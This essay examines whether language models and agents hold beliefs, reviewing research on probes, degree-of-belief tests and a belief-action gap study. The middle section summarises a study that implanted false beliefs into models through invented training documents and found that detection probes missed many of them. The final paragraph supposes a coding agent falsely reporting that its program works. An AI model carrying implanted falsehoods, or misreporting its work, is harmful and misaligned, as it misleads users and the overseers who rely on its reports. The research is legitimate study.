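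The main example in *AI Wellbeing* is a group of language agents in Smallville, a simulated town. A program stores each agent's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream", then uses a language model to pick out the important ones and plan the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. *AI Wellbeing* points out that these conversations had little in common besides the party.

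The paper concludes that such agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. On theories based on behaviour, including Dennett's, the party is good evidence of these states. Fodor's theory requires internal states that can be true or false, cause things and largely fit our everyday generalisations about belief, and the sentences in the memory stream seem to qualify. On Schwitzgebel's theory, agents without experiences could be borderline believers at most. Psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in a scientific account of the human mind, might exclude language agents because they are built so differently from us. Theories may also give different answers about self-driving cars and about language models on their own, which may lack stable desires. *AI Wellbeing* places simple sensors near microbes in behavioural complexity, and language agents very close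 to adult humans.

The application of Fodor's theory is too hasty. A stored sentence such as "The party starts at five" can be true or false because English speakers gave the words their meaning, so Searle would say it has only derived intentionality, like the French sentence about thirst. A sentence can also sit in a file without affecting anything. To count as a belief, the sentence must at least guide what the agent does, and we have to check that by experiment.

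Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, rates thermostats and language agents on one scale of agency. Ferreira lists nine elements and gives a system one point for each that is fully present and half a point for each that is partly present. A thermostat scores 22% of the possible total, the same as a scheduled automation rule. A chatbot without lasting memory scores 33%, a game-playing agent that learns by playing itself scores 50%, and a coding agent scores 56%.

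To count as an agent, a system must have each of five particular elements at least partly, whatever its percentage score. One of these is the ability to weigh how much a situation matters in light of what the system has stored. The thermostat only compares the temperature with its stored set point, so it isn't an agent. It also scores 10% on a separate list for systems that act on somebody's behalf, because whoever turns the dial gives it a minimal task. Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. The chatbot also lacks the ability to weigh what matters, so it isn't an agent either. With lasting memory and tools, it partly gains that ability and becomes a minimal agent, with a score of 39%.

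Like Bennett, Ferreira combines a scale with a minimum that the thermostat does not meet. But the scores record Ferreira's own judgement of which elements are present, and Ferreira reports no experiments. The scores also measure agency rather than belief, so a thermostat might fail to be an agent and still represent the temperature.

### What a belief inside a language model would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. Researchers can record its internal activity while it processes a sentence, then train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether the sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, it may have found where the model represents truth, or only something that usually goes with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for telling whether a representation is belief-like, each of which it can meet to a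 greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it gives consistent answers when we rephrase, negate or combine sentences.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Earlier researchers went wrong by relying on accuracy alone. One set of probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not detected truth in general.

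A thermostat does surprisingly well on two of the standards. The curl of its strip is usually accurate, and the thermostat certainly uses it, since bending the strip by hand will start or stop the furnace. But the thermostat can't negate or combine its three sentences, and they cover only one subject, so if we want to deny that it has beliefs, we have to rely on coherence and uniformity.

### Testing language models' beliefs

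In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that language models behaved in too few ways for anyone to find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because the models didn't make long-term plans. That is no longer true of agents, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a good deal of order even in answers to single questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. Then they tested whether one number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

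They inferred this number from some answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Some questions posed the same problem in different ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. A rational agent would treat these alike. Weaker models often needed more certainty before they would bet, while the strongest models showed little of this inconsistency.

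A single number predicts many kinds of answer from these models. For the best models, it still worked on kinds of question and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their formula. A thermostat lacks this kind of unity because, although one number predicts everything it does, it has only one output. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

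The results also bear on whose beliefs these are. When two models reasoned about a case several times before giving a probability, about half the variation in their answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So the degree of belief depends on the written reasoning as well as the network.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models 24 false beliefs, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). For each belief, they trained a model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. To check whether the model did more than repeat the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told it that its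 training had included something false, and had another model argue with it.

The model usually retained the more plausible falsehoods, using them in related tasks and defending them in argument, and longer reasoning made little difference. It retained falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge less reliably. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes designed to detect implanted falsehoods missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the other falsehoods, though Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe may be detecting traces of the unusual training rather than disbelief.

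In the cake example, the model's mistake affects code, safety advice and a budget, so we can identify it as a mistake about baking without asking what anyone intended. We couldn't do this with the thermostat. If somebody installs the code, the oven's own thermostat will hold 450°F as set, without making a mistake itself.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested whether trained beliefs had effects specific to their content. In four sets of tests, models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. For two other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points. But some behaviour, such as giving up on hard problems, changed in much the same way whichever negative belief the model had, so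 not every effect depended on the belief's content.

A model can also have information and fail to act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small grid to a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it received the full map but no record of earlier moves. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and its choices to estimate which positions it preferred. They then measured how much worse its move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, this gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still chose that direction.

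The averages depend on a weak estimate of the model's preferences. That estimate predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, when guessing among four directions would get about 25%. The three collisions don't depend on the estimate. They show that a correct report doesn't establish that a model will use the information it reports, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein treat use as a separate standard.

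### "Just a thermostat" and "even a thermostat"

Bennett objected to ascribing beliefs to a thermostat because one short rule covers everything it does. No such rule covers AlphaGo's moves or the answers about kidney disease, so his objection doesn't support calling a language-model agent just a thermostat, if that means it is only a mechanism and so believes nothing. Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough for thought would still apply to a language model, but the thermostat doesn't support that argument because it runs no program.

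If even a thermostat has beliefs, it follows at most that a language-model agent has beliefs in McCarthy's minimal sense, not that it can doubt, remember or notice a contradiction. A more complex system also doesn't always act more consistently on what it detects. gpt-oss-20b reported a wall and then walked into it, while a working thermostat never registers that the room is too cold and then leaves the furnace off.

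McCarthy's way of using beliefs to find faults carries over better than either slogan. In his example of an overheated house, it distinguished a false belief from a failed attempt to act. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program works when it doesn't. If the agent believed a test log that somebody had altered, correcting the log or having the agent rerun the tests should be enough. But if the agent's notes already record a failed test, a better log won't help, and its developers need to find out why it didn't act on those notes.
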